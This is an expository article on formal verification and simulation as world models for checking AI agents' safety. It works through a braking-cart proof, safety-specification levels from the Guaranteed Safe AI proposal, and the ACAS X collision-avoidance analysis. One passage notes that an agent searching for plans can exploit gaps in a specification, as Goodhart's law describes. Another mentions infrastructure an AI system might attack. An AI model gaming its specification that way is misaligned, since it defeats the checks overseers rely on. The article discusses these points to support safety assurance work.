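# Formal Verification and Simulation as World Models for AI Agents

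## What a world model does for a planning agent

A world model is a description of part of the world that lets its user predict what an action will do. In artificial intelligence, the term is mostly used for planning agents, which choose actions by predicting and comparing their consequences. Examples include a warehouse robot picking a route and a self-driving car deciding whether to pull out. Engineers build world models in two ways. For formal verification, they write equations and logical rules with exact meanings so that they can prove statements about every future the rules permit. For simulation, they write a program or train a neural network that quickly produces likely futures, then run it many times. The choice matters most when somebody has to judge whether the agent is safe, because a proof supports different claims from a long record of harmless trial runs.

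*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea of a world model from the psychologist Kenneth Craik to Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture. In 1943 Craik proposed that organisms carry working models of the physical world in their minds and try out actions there first. In 1990 Dyna applied the idea to reinforcement learning, the training of agents through trial and reward. A Dyna agent learns a model from real experience and plans with it while it continues to act. The paper adds that researchers still don't agree on what a world model is or how to build one. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of models for robots, counts only predictors that are at least partly learned from data. That definition would exclude Newton's laws, though an engineer can use them to plan a braking manoeuvre. For questions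 of safety, it is more useful to define a world model as whatever the agent, or the person assessing it, uses to predict what an action will do to the world.

### The planning loop

The agent starts with an estimate of the current state *s*, the quantities that matter for the task, such as a vehicle's position and speed. Given *s* and a possible action *a*, the model predicts the next state, *s′ = f(s, a)*, or, where the outcome is uncertain, a probability *P(s′ | s, a)* for each possible next state. The agent can feed *s′* back into the model with another action and repeat the process to produce a rollout, one simulated future from a starting state. It then evaluates the rollout, for instance by adding up progress towards the goal and rejecting any future that contains a collision. After evaluating many candidate plans, the agent carries out the first action of the best one, takes a new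 sensor reading and begins again.

In practice the agent seldom observes the state itself. It has only a camera image or a noisy distance reading, so it must keep a running estimate, called a belief, of what the state probably is. The Shanghai team writes the loop in this form and uses *P\** for the real world's behaviour. The agent never has *P\**, only a model *P*. The model gap is the difference between what *P* predicts or allows and what the world does.

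*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* separates plausible predictions from "controllable" ones, which respond correctly to the robot's actions, and from "actionable" ones, which measurably improve decisions or learning. For example, a video generator might show a vehicle stopping in front of a wall whichever command it receives. Each clip would look plausible, but an agent that planned with the generator would learn nothing about when to brake.

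A world model can also serve an assessor, such as a safety engineer or certifier, who checks the agent's plans before the agent acts on them. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), another survey, lists evaluation among the uses of such models, alongside control and planning. An agent needs quick predictions that rank its options correctly, and it can often recover from a poor prediction at the next step. An assessor has to consider what could happen when a sensor degrades or an assumption fails, however unlikely that is. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) describes this as a difference between prediction and assurance, and observes that today's learned models usually leave operating assumptions and safety limits outside the model. The agent and the assessor need not share a model, and one reason to use separate ones is that an error in a shared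 model misleads both in the same direction.

### One cart, examined twice

In a simple example, a robot cart moves along a straight track at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and must stop before reaching it. Every 0.1 s, its controller chooses to accelerate at up to 2 m/s², hold its speed, or brake. The engineers assume that the brakes slow the cart at 5 m/s². *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves that robots similar to this cart, but more complex, cannot collide with a stationary obstacle.

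From 10 m/s the cart needs two seconds and *v²/2b* = 100/10 = 10 metres to stop. At that speed it also travels a metre between decisions. If the obstacle is 10.5 m away and the controller lets the cart roll on, the obstacle will be 9.5 m away at the next decision, and even full braking won't prevent a collision.

A formal physical model of the cart consists of equations and rules: distance shrinks at a rate equal to the speed, speed changes at a rate equal to the chosen acceleration, that acceleration lies between −5 and 2 m/s², and no more than 0.1 s passes between decisions. Engineers call this mixture of separate decisions and continuous motion a hybrid system. The rules can leave the choice of acceleration open. The model is then nondeterministic, meaning that it allows a set of behaviours without giving them probabilities. The assessor tries to prove that the distance stays above zero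 from every permitted starting point and under every permitted sequence of choices. Mitsch and colleagues point out that a test runs one version of the software with, say, a top speed of 2 m/s, whereas a proof can use symbols in place of numbers and so cover all speeds up to any top speed *V* at once. A proof can also cover a whole family of controllers, so a later improvement to the planner does not necessarily require a new proof.

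An approximate simulator of the cart is a program or trained network that computes the cart's motion numerically, step by step, with no proved bound on its error. The assessor picks a starting distance, floor condition and sensor noise at random, lets the controller drive, records whether the cart hit anything, and repeats this thousands of times. Such a simulator can include camera images, worn tyres or people walking around, for which nobody has usable equations. It can also be entirely learned. Google's Project Genie, released in January 2026, generates an explorable world from a picture or a line of text, although Mint reported that its worlds began to degrade after about a minute.

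Formal verification can establish whether a failure is possible, while simulation measures how often it occurs in a set of runs. Suppose a faulty controller holds a cart at 10 m/s until a reading shows 10.99 m or less remaining, and then brakes. Readings come once per metre, so the first one at or under the threshold falls somewhere between 9.99 and 10.99 m, depending on where the cart started. The cart needs 10 m to stop, so it crashes from about one starting point in a hundred. An assessor who runs 100 simulations from random starting points has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or roughly 37%, chance of seeing no collision. An assessor who tries to prove that the cart never crashes cannot complete the proof, because after a reading of 10.995 m the controller doesn't brake, and the next reading is 9.995 m, which is too short a distance to stop.

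Both assessors could have used the same equations here, so the proof's advantage comes from covering every case. However, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) notes that formal verification may be impossible for complex autonomous systems, and that real-world trials may be dangerous during development. It turns instead to simulation, and describes three uses that are more focused than random runs: searching for disturbances that make the system fail, searching for the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. A targeted search would probably find the cart's fault within minutes, but a search that found no fault would not prove that the cart had none.

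### Soundness and precision

A description is sound if it never rules out something that really happens, and precise if it rules out a great deal. Suppose a traveller with a flight to catch asks how long the drive to the airport takes. The answer "somewhere between twenty minutes and four hours" holds on practically any day, even when a lorry overturns on the motorway, but it is not much help in deciding when to leave. The more precise answer "forty-two minutes" is helpful nearly every day, but relying on it makes the traveller miss the plane on the day of the accident.

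People who prove safety care most about soundness, so they use an over-approximation, a model that allows everything the real system can do and perhaps more. For the cart, this might be a model in which the brakes deliver anything from 5 to 8 m/s². If the cart cannot hit the obstacle in that model, it cannot hit it in reality either, as long as the real brakes stay within that range. But the controller has to plan for the weakest braking every time, so it will often stop well short of the obstacle. At the extreme, a model in which obstacles may appear anywhere at any moment is sound, but no moving cart can be proved safe in it.

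Builders of simulators mostly want to predict the likely stopping point precisely, to within a few centimetres if possible. Precision is more useful than soundness for choosing between two routes. However, writing a model in formal notation does not make it sound. If the equations fix the braking at exactly 5 m/s² and the real figure varies, the model is as unsound as any neural network, although it is easier to read.

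### A scale of world models

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that an AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee built from a world model, a safety specification (a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable) and a verifier, which establishes whether the system meets the specification in that model. The paper places world models on a scale from 0 to 5 and verifiers on a separate scale. The table gives the levels for world models, with cart examples that are not in the paper.

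| Level | World model | What it could be for the cart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the implementation | A controller trained on recordings of past stops |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A network that predicts the next camera image from the last one and the command |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to particular human-made models | A system that proposes theories of how load, speed and floor affect braking, and gives the textbook theory a fair share of probability |
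| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps drafted with machine learning, that human experts have audited in full | A braking model whose every cause and probability the brake engineers have gone through |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | Braking equations with a proof that they allow everything physics allows the cart to do |
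| 5 | None; the specification holds in all possible worlds | The control program never commands more than 2 m/s², whatever its sensors report |

Levels 2 and 3 use probabilistic causal models, which describe which quantities influence which others and how strongly, so a user can work out the effect of deliberately changing one of them. The "sound abstraction" at level 4 is a precise version of the over-approximation in the airport example. Each real state corresponds to one or more model states, and the model must allow a matching step for every step the real system can take.

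Levels 0 and 5 both lack a world model. At level 0 nobody has written down the assumptions about the world, while a level 5 claim needs none because it is true however the world behaves. Level 5 claims are therefore the strongest kind, but they are narrow. "The cart never hits the obstacle" cannot be a level 5 claim, because in some possible worlds the brakes fail. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model one can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, whereas safety usually concerns outcomes.

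The order ranks how much safety an approach would grant "if successfully implemented", not how feasible it is. According to the paper, a level 4 model grounded in physics would probably require immense computation. The paper also places models that engineers write by hand, such as those for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5. That seems generous for the cart, whose figure of 5 m/s² would come from a test track and a supplier's data sheet rather than from fundamental law. Even perfect knowledge of physical law would leave a similar gap because, according to a footnote in the paper, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that the laws of physics do not contain. One system can combine strong models of its engineered parts with weaker models of the people around it.

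Dalrymple and colleagues respond to doubts that anyone can model a complicated world well enough for the upper levels to matter. They argue, among other things, that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would itself be evidence that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This shows only that accurate prediction is possible, which a level 1 simulator might achieve. The upper levels also need a model that people can audit or prove things about. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a model of human behaviour may not be both accurate and interpretable. They propose using a nondeterministic model that permits a whole set of human behaviours, and requiring the agent to be safe under each of them. This keeps the model readable and sound, but has the drawback, again, of making the agent more cautious.

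### Verification and validation

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The radar was actually picking up echoes from the rising moon. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) argues that a proof that the warning program was correct would not have prevented the alarm. Such a proof relates a program to a specification, and people write both in terms of the same model of the world, which in this case did not include the moon. Smith adds that simulation has the same limitation because it also runs inside a model.

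Engineers therefore distinguish between several checks, two of which are called verification. In formal methods, verification means proving that a model has some property. In NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), it means checking that a model or simulation meets its own requirements and specifications, such as the mathematics it is supposed to implement. The standard defines validation as determining how accurately the model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses".

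With the cart, verifying the model's consequences means checking whether the equations of motion and the controller's rules together imply that no collision occurs. Verifying the code means checking whether the program computes what the equations state. Even if the equations are correct, a simulator that moves the cart in steps of 0.1 s and checks for overlap with the obstacle only at the end of each step can miss a collision between a small cart and a thin post, because the cart travels a metre in each step. Validation means measuring how the real cart behaves on the warehouse floor. If the floor is wet and the brakes deliver 4 m/s², the cart needs 12.5 m to stop and will hit an obstacle 12 m away, even if the proof that it would stop in time contains no errors. The same model might be valid for a dry warehouse and invalid for the yard outside, which is why NASA ties validation to intended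 use.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how errors in the model weaken a proof's guarantee. If a proof covers *n* steps and the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, the system meets its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. The cart makes 36,000 decisions in an hour. If *ε* is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of meeting the specification for that hour is about 96.5%, even if the proof has no errors. The value of *ε* has to come from measurements of the real cart because it can't be derived from the model itself.

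## Stating what has to be shown

Before anyone can prove or test the statement "the cart is safe", someone has to say what must not happen, for how long, under which conditions, and how often it would be tolerable in the warehouse. The answers determine what the world model has to contain. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the right level of detail depends on the specification and on where people will use the system, and they do not ask for a complete model of the world.

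### The parts of a safety claim

A claim starts with a forbidden outcome, which determines what the model must include. If the outcome is contact with the obstacle, the model needs distance, speed and little else. If it is injury, the model also needs the people in the warehouse, the weight of the cart and some account of how hard a blow the human body can take. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), a critique of proposals like that of Dalrymple and colleagues, gives a real example. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to guarantee that bugs would not cause the Perseverance rover's Mars landing software to fail. They did not need a model of Mars for this, as they would have to guarantee a successful landing. The broader guarantee would have been more useful, because one analysis that Dickson cites attributes only about 20%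 of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software.

A specification that forbids an outcome must also state a goal, because a cart that never leaves its charger would satisfy a ban on collisions. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, suggests treating the two requirements together as a "reach-avoid" problem, in which the cart must reach the loading bay while avoiding the obstacle.

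The time horizon matters because a small probability per trip can add up. Fifty carts that each make 200 trips a day complete 3.65 million trips a year. At one collision per million trips, they would have three or four collisions a year on average. The horizon also limits the choice of method. A simulator can cover an hour or a year but cannot run forever, so a claim without a time limit needs an argument that covers all later steps at once.

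Without conditions of use, the cart could not meet any strict claim, since a box might fall from a shelf five metres in front of it. Narrow conditions make a proof easier, but someone at the warehouse then has to maintain them, for example by keeping the floor dry. Test results depend on conditions too. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car that completes a million miles without a safety driver stepping in. Its failure rate is then probably below one per million miles in the same operating domain, but this may stop being true if human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

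Finally, somebody has to decide what probability of failure to tolerate, which is a value judgement. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally like society to make this judgement through collective deliberation. A low probability is also less reassuring if someone is trying to cause the failure. The faulty controller described earlier crashes from only about one starting point in a hundred, but a saboteur who can choose the starting point can make it crash every time. Dickson argues that a 1% estimate of the chance that a DNA synthesis machine produces a dangerous pathogen is much less interesting than a guarantee that it never will.

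### Three claims about the cart

Suppose the engineers claim that the cart never collides if the brakes deliver at least 5 m/s², the distance sensor works, and the obstacle is stationary and at least 12 m away at the start. This claim involves no probabilities, so a nondeterministic formal model is enough to prove it. A single crash in simulation can refute it, but no number of clean runs can prove it.

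The claim *the cart collides with probability at most one in a million per trip* needs a model with probabilities. An assessor can draw trips at random in a simulator and count the collisions, though this takes millions of runs. The assessor can instead build on the proof of the first claim, which covers every trip on which its assumptions hold. A collision can then happen only when an assumption fails. If the brakes underperform on at most four trips in ten million, the sensor fails on at most three, and an obstacle moves or turns up too close on at most two, the probability of a collision is at most nine in ten million. The engineers have to get these three figures from measurements.

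Failure probabilities can safely be added even if the failures are related, but they can't safely be multiplied unless the failures are independent. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the standard calculation for backup components. If each of two distance sensors fails on at most one trip in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both fail together on at most one trip in a million. If a cloud of dust could blind both sensors at once, that figure would be far too low.

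The engineers might prefer to show that *the cart collides less often than a human driver would on the same trips*. They then need the human collision rate, either from incident records or from a simulator with people at the controls. A nondeterministic model of human behaviour is less help here, because it doesn't give the probabilities needed to calculate a rate. Some simulator errors partly cancel out in the comparison. For example, a floor that is slightly too slippery is too slippery for both drivers. Other errors don't, such as unrealistic camera images that confuse the cart's software but not a person. A proof can still settle the comparison if it gives an upper limit on the cart's collision rate that is below the rate measured for people.

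### Kinds of guarantee

Dickson distinguishes between guarantees and mere estimates, and expects that for systems in the physical world engineers will mostly have to make do with estimates. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls this a false dichotomy and describes three kinds of proof:

- A yes-or-no proof settles a statement such as "subsystems A and B never operate at the same time".
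- A proof of a sound bound shows that a probability lies below some number, for example that a component has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C.
- A proof of convergence shows only that an estimate would reach the right answer if the computer ran for long enough.

A convergent estimate can be badly wrong when someone reads it. Suppose the cart crashes only when it crosses a patch of oil, which happens on one trip in 100,000. After 10,000 simulated trips, there is about a 90% chance that the simulator has produced no such crashes, in which case the estimated risk is zero. According to the defence, an estimate may miss cases like this, but it becomes steadily more trustworthy with computation. That is true on average, but the estimate alone is not enough to tell how much more computation it needs. More computation also does not close the model gap, because it brings the estimate closer only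 to the probability in the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 by the strength of the assurance they provide. The cart examples in the table are not from their paper.

| Level | What the verifier does | What it could be for the cart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee | An engineer watches a few stops and is satisfied |
| 1–2 | Runs tests, improvised at level 1 and standardised at level 2 | Fifty stops on a fixed course |
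| 3 | Fills in a test template at random | Random distances, loads and floors |
| 4–5 | Uses each result to choose a harder test; at level 5, also looks at the system's internal states | A search that moves from near misses towards a crash |
| 6–7 | Samples in a way that would eventually cover every input; at level 7, starts where failures seem likeliest | Sampling that begins with starting distances close to the braking threshold |
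| 8 | Does the same, with a formula for how much it has not yet covered | A report that 2% of starting conditions remain unexamined |
| 9 | Gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero | A computer-checked proof that the cart stops in time |
| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read and check | A one-page argument from the stopping distance |

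Testing is in the lower half of the scale, and proof is at the top. According to the paper, strong guarantees require levels 8 to 10, and level 9 is enough for a formal proof, even one too long for anyone to read, because a few hundred lines of code can check it and people need to understand only that code.

The scale is less clear about ordinary statistics. It places random test templates only at level 3, but thousands of independent random trials give an upper limit on the failure rate at a stated confidence level, which is more than a heuristic. The scale also leaves out the quality of the world model, which is rated on a separate scale, so a level 9 proof about a poor model of the brakes may be weaker evidence than fifty stops with the real cart.

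### Writing the claim in temporal logic

For a program to check a claim, somebody has to write it in a formal language. Linear temporal logic, which *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) describes as a long-standing standard for this purpose, adds expressions about time to ordinary logic. The main ones, as *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) lists them, are *always* (**G**), *eventually* (**F**) and *until* (**U**). Signal temporal logic attaches time limits to them and applies them to continuous quantities such as speed. If *d* is the distance to the obstacle in metres and *v* is the cart's speed, an engineer might write:

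**G** ( *d* ≤ 12 → **F**[0, 3] *v* = 0 )

The formula means that at every moment, if the obstacle is 12 metres away or less, the cart will be standing still at some point in the next three seconds. The real cart can do this, since it needs only two seconds to brake from 10 m/s. But a cart that drives into the obstacle at full speed also satisfies the formula, because the crash stops it. The engineer therefore has to add the requirement that *d* always be above zero.

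Mistakes like this are easy to overlook. *DeepSTL* (2021) describes the difficulty of learning to translate English requirements into logic as a major obstacle to the wider use of formal methods. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023) reports experiments in which people judged what temporal logic specifications meant for a system's behaviour. It concludes that such specifications are not inherently easy for humans to interpret, and that formal methods experts overestimate how easy they are.

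This weakens one argument for formal specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues expect them to help regulators and the public with oversight, because outsiders can inspect a written specification, but inspection helps little if people misread the formula. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes that narrow AI tools could search for surprising consequences of a draft specification. For the formula above, such a tool might show the crash that satisfies it, which an engineer would understand immediately.

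### Harms that nobody can list

Some harms are hard to express in any formula. Dickson asks how to define misinformation, given that an authentic photograph can mislead when shown out of context. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that formal safety specifications for chatbots seem intractable, but recommends the approach for areas such as electrical grids and supply chains.

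In the online discussion of Dickson's post, a commenter extended the objection with a software example. A programmer can prove that a program is free of certain memory errors, or that it never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. But the program might also send a series of ordinary internet requests that happen to trigger an unknown bug in an old MySQL database on somebody else's server. To rule this out, the proof would have to cover the code of every system the program might contact, and the specification would have to cover bugs nobody has found. The programmer could instead prove that the program never affects anything, but such a program would be useless. The commenter thought the same problem would be much harder in biology, where nobody has the source code.

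Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper with Dalrymple and colleagues, described a more limited aim elsewhere in the discussion. He wants to prove particular properties of the infrastructure that an AI system might attack, for example that the infrastructure's software has no security holes. In the database example, this would mean verifying the server instead of every program that might send it a request. For DNA synthesis, Omohundro would let a regulator or committee decide which sequences are safe, and prove only that the machine makes nothing without a valid digital signature.

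This answers the objection for the systems it covers, because an engineer can specify "makes only signed sequences" but not "causes no harm". It does not help if the regulator signs a dangerous sequence, or if the attacker uses a machine without the lock. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds welcomes formally verified tools and software but denies that they can replace other work on AI safety.

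Gaps in the wording of a specification become more dangerous when an agent searches for plans that satisfy it. Another participant in the discussion observed that the design rules for bridges work because the engineers who follow them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to collapse could probably obey them all. Dalrymple and colleagues connect this problem with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. One remedy they discuss is a conservative specification, which is sufficient for safety but stricter than necessary. For example, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests checking whether any protein of a virus could help it enter a human cell, without trying to predict the illness the virus would cause. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

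### Recognising failure in a simulator

A simulator produces futures without anyone having to list the harms beforehand, but somebody or something still has to decide which rollouts count as failures. If each trip lasts 20 seconds, a person would need more than 230 days of nonstop viewing to watch a million of them, so in practice a rule such as *d* ≤ 0 or a trained classifier has to judge most of them. The rule can leave out the same harms as a formula in temporal logic, and the classifier makes errors of its own. On a third scale, which ranks safety specifications from 0 to 7, Dalrymple and colleagues put human judges at level 1, natural-language rules interpreted by a black-box AI system at level 2, and hand-written formal rules for limited properties at level 3.

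Simulation does have an advantage here, because people often recognise a harm they had not thought to define. An engineer who replays a few hundred stops might notice that the cart brakes so sharply that boxes slide off the front. She can then write a rule against falling boxes and check all the stored rollouts against it. But she will notice this only if the simulator includes loose boxes, just as a simulation would reveal the database failure only if it included that server and its bug.

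### Short guarantees and a safe fallback

Dickson allows that engineers may obtain guarantees about rough approximations of a system's behaviour "over short periods of time". Dalrymple and colleagues think short-term guarantees can be useful if operators keep renewing them. Operators would deploy the system for a limited period, then verify it again, and shut it down or switch it to a safe mode if the verification failed. A shorter period makes each verification easier but leaves less time to complete it.

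*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design called black-box simplex, which pairs an advanced controller with a simpler, more cautious one. The verifier checks only that, after the next step or two, the cautious controller could still bring the system back to safety, so it does not have to show that the advanced controller is safe in the long run. For the cart, the cautious controller brakes as hard as it can. Suppose the cart is travelling at 10 m/s, 11.5 m from the obstacle, and the planner proposes holding that speed for another 0.1 s. That would leave 10.5 m, and braking takes 10 m, so the cart may continue. At the next decision the planner proposes the same thing, but this would leave only 9.5 m. The cautious controller takes over immediately and stops the cart half a metre short of the obstacle. Each check covers only one decision and the braking that might follow,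 but together the checks protect the whole approach. Every new sensor reading also corrects the predicted position, so small errors do not build up over the trip.

The method depends on having a safe state to fall back to. A cart can usually stop where it is, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can safely switch off a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving, so the car needs a trustworthy backup system to bring it to a safe state. Some actions have no fallback, since nobody can take back a pathogen design once it is published. Guarantees that cover only a short period can also miss harms that develop slowly. A cart that leaks a little brake fluid might pass every check on one trip but leave the floor slippery for the next.

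## Proving a plan safe in a formal physical model

To prove that the cart stops in time on every trip, however long, an engineer writes its motion and controller as one mathematical model, states the property in logic, finds a condition that stays true after every step, and has a computer check the proof. For the cart, this takes only school algebra. The same method, applied to a model with more variables, has revealed unsafe advice in a collision-avoidance system for airliners.

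### The cart as a hybrid program

*Safe AI for CPS*, by Fulton and Platzer, reviews proof methods for vehicles and other computer-controlled machines and describes a small programming language for hybrid systems. The program below models the cart in that language, where *d* is the distance to the obstacle, *v* is speed, *a* is acceleration and *t* is a clock.

```
( ( (?G; a := A)  ∪  (a := −B) );
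  t := 0;
  { d′ = −v,  v′ = a,  t′ = 1   &   v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T } )*
```

The first line is the controller's decision. The sign ∪ means a choice between accelerating at *A* and braking at *B*, and ?*G* allows the first option only if a condition *G* holds. The second line resets the clock. The third line gives the equations of motion, in which a prime mark means a rate of change. The conditions after the & sign stop the cart from rolling backwards and let at most *T* seconds pass before the next decision. The star repeats everything any number of times. In the example, *A* is 2 m/s², *B* is 5 m/s² and *T* is 0.1 s. The program omits holding the speed, which always needs less room than accelerating.

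The property to prove is:

*v*² ≤ 2*Bd* → [cart] *d* ≥ 0

The formula means that, for positive *A*, *B* and *T*, if the cart starts with *v*² ≤ 2*Bd*, then *d* is at least zero in every state the program can reach. The square brackets mean "after every possible run", so a single crash would make the formula false.

### The invariant

The engineer cannot prove *d* ≥ 0 by checking that each decision preserves it, because a cart travelling at 10 m/s half a metre from the obstacle satisfies *d* ≥ 0 but is about to crash. The proof needs a stronger condition that also guarantees enough room to stop. The stopping distance is *v*²/(2*B*), so the natural candidate is *v*² ≤ 2*Bd*, which implies *d* ≥ 0 because a square is never negative. The engineer must then show that neither braking nor accelerating can violate this condition.

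Under braking, the quantity 2*Bd* − *v*² changes at the rate 2*B*(−*v*) − 2*v*(−*B*), which is zero. The remaining distance shrinks exactly as fast as the stopping distance, so if the condition held when braking began, it still holds when the cart stops.

Accelerating can break the condition, and *G* has to prevent this. After *T* seconds of acceleration the cart has a speed of *v* + *AT* and has covered *vT* + *AT*²/2. For the condition to hold at that moment, the controller needs

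(*v* + *AT*)² ≤ 2*B*(*d* − *vT* − *AT*²/2)

Solving for *d* gives the condition *G*:

*d* ≥ *v*²/2*B* + (*A*/*B* + 1)(*AT*²/2 + *Tv*)

At 10 m/s this comes to 10 + 1.4 × 1.01, or 11.41 metres. A cart that accelerates from there for 0.1 s covers 1.01 m, reaches 10.2 m/s and then needs 10.40 m to stop, which is the distance it has left. If the next decision comes sooner, the cart has used less room, so the condition still holds.

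The condition therefore holds at the start and after any number of rounds, whatever the controller chooses. However, *d* ≥ 0 still lets the cart touch the obstacle as it comes to rest. Replacing ≤ with < in the starting condition, and ≥ with > in *G* and the result, rules this out.

The argument covers every starting state that satisfies *v*² ≤ 2*Bd*, including a cart at 4 m/s with 1.6 m to go and one at 20 m/s with 40 m to go. A simulated run covers only one such state. The argument also doesn't depend on particular values of *A*, *B* and *T*, so it applies to a cart with weaker brakes if the engineer puts the right figure into *G*. Because *G* restricts only when the cart may accelerate, any kind of planner can choose whether to accelerate when *G* allows it.

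Fulton and Platzer's own example adds a disturbance, which for the cart could be a slope that pushes it forwards. If the push can reach 1 m/s², the brakes may slow the cart at only 4 m/s², so it may accelerate only if it has more than 14.28 m left. The model includes no probabilities for the push. Fulton and Platzer argue that an engineer can't safely ignore a disturbance that happens only 5% of the time, because it may still happen during a long drive.

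A theorem prover is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. KeYmaera X, the prover that Fulton and Platzer use, breaks a statement about a hybrid program into smaller ones until only arithmetic remains. No algorithm can prove or disprove all such statements, so people have to supply some steps, and the invariant is often the hardest to find.

### Proof without stepping through time

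The cart proof doesn't involve calculating where the cart will be at any given moment. Steve Omohundro made this point more generally in the online discussion of Dickson's critique. A commenter had objected that nobody can calculate a complex system's behaviour far into the future, even if everything is calculable in principle. Omohundro replied that simulation is only one way to prove properties of a system, and gave the example of a harmonic oscillator, such as a weight on a spring. Its equation is *mx*″ = −*kx*, where *m* is the mass, *k* the stiffness of the spring and *x* the distance from the resting position.

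A weight on a spring has energy *E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*². This energy is constant because its rate of change, *v*(−*kx*) + *kxv*, is zero. Since neither term can be negative, neither can exceed *E*. Suppose someone pulls a 1 kg weight on a spring of 4 N/m out by 10 cm and lets go. The energy is 0.02 joules, so the weight will never be more than 10 cm from its resting position or move faster than 20 cm/s. A crude simulator that advances in steps of 0.1 s, holding speed and force constant within each step, adds 4% to the energy every time. After about 3.5 s, its simulated weight swings twice as far as it should. Better numerical methods reduce this error, but a simulation can still cover only a finite time.

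The commenter doubted that complex cognitive systems built from neural networks have such simplifications. Omohundro accepted that their behaviour is hard to predict in detail, but thought that people could impose constraints on them and prove that they obey them. The cart example partly supports him, because its proof holds even for a planner nobody understands. But somebody had to find the right quantity, and that quantity has to stay constant whatever the surroundings do. If a child keeps pushing the weight, its energy changes and the bound no longer holds.

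### Advice for pilots

ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed for large aircraft. It advises pilots to climb, descend, or avoid doing one of the two. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) used KeYmaera X to work out when this advice is safe. They defined a near collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

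ACAS X chooses its advice from a table of scores. Its designers computed the scores from a probabilistic model, giving a large penalty to near collisions and a small one to alerts, since pilots stop trusting a system that interrupts them constantly. The table divides the possible encounters into more than 29 million regions, too many to put into a hybrid program, so Jeannin and colleagues left the table out of the proof. For each piece of advice, they derived a formula for the positions and speeds from which following the advice prevents a near collision, and proved the formula correct. They then compared the formulas with the table.

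For the advice "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", the proof uses the least vigorous response that still complies. The aircraft accelerates upwards at a quarter of *g*, the acceleration of gravity, until it reaches the required rate, and then climbs steadily. Every other permitted response keeps the aircraft on or above this path, so, as with the cart, one worst case covers infinitely many others. An intruder that stays far enough below the path, or far enough to the side, is safe whichever response the pilot chooses. Later versions of the proof allow for a delay before the pilot reacts, for a second piece of advice that corrects the first, and for encounters in three dimensions.

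The proofs involved up to 18 variables and took a lot of manual work, mostly to simplify the arithmetic until Mathematica, a commercial algebra program, could handle it. The team also needed two versions of each formula, which they proved equivalent. One refers to all future times and is easier to prove correct, while the other does not refer to time and is quick to evaluate.

The team then evaluated the quick version at all 648 billion combinations of values scored in the table, which took about eight days on ten computers with 48 cores each. In about 15 billion cases, the table's advice did not meet the condition for being safe even if the pilot follows it forever, although other advice did. Many of these cases were harmless because ACAS X could correct its advice later. When the team allowed for a correction, between 32 million and 899 million cases remained, depending on how quickly and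 how hard they assumed the pilot would react.

In one example, an aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute towards an intruder that is 600 feet above it and descending at 1,500 feet per minute. They will pass in 20 seconds. If the pilot keeps climbing at that rate, the aircraft will pass about 560 feet above the intruder. But the table advises the pilot not to climb. If the pilot levels off, the aircraft gains only about 70 feet while the intruder descends 500, so they pass roughly 30 feet apart unless ACAS X changes its advice. In another example, both aircraft are descending and the table advises the pilot to maintain the descent. Even the steepest descent that ACAS X can request afterwards would not prevent a near collision, but an early climb would have.

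The ACAS X team had independently found the first of these faults by testing in simulation and was correcting it, so that fault is not evidence that proof finds faults that simulation misses. With the formulas, Jeannin and colleagues could check each stored case against all the pilot's permitted responses at once and identify better advice where it existed. They passed encounters based on the remaining cases to the designers for further tests.

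They call the comparison with the table a thorough test rather than a proof that ACAS X is safe, because it covers only the stored points, and ACAS X interpolates between them. The comparison also assumes perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions. The formulas assume that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) criticise earlier analyses for restricting the intruder's manoeuvres so severely, and model the encounter as a game instead.

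### Reachable sets

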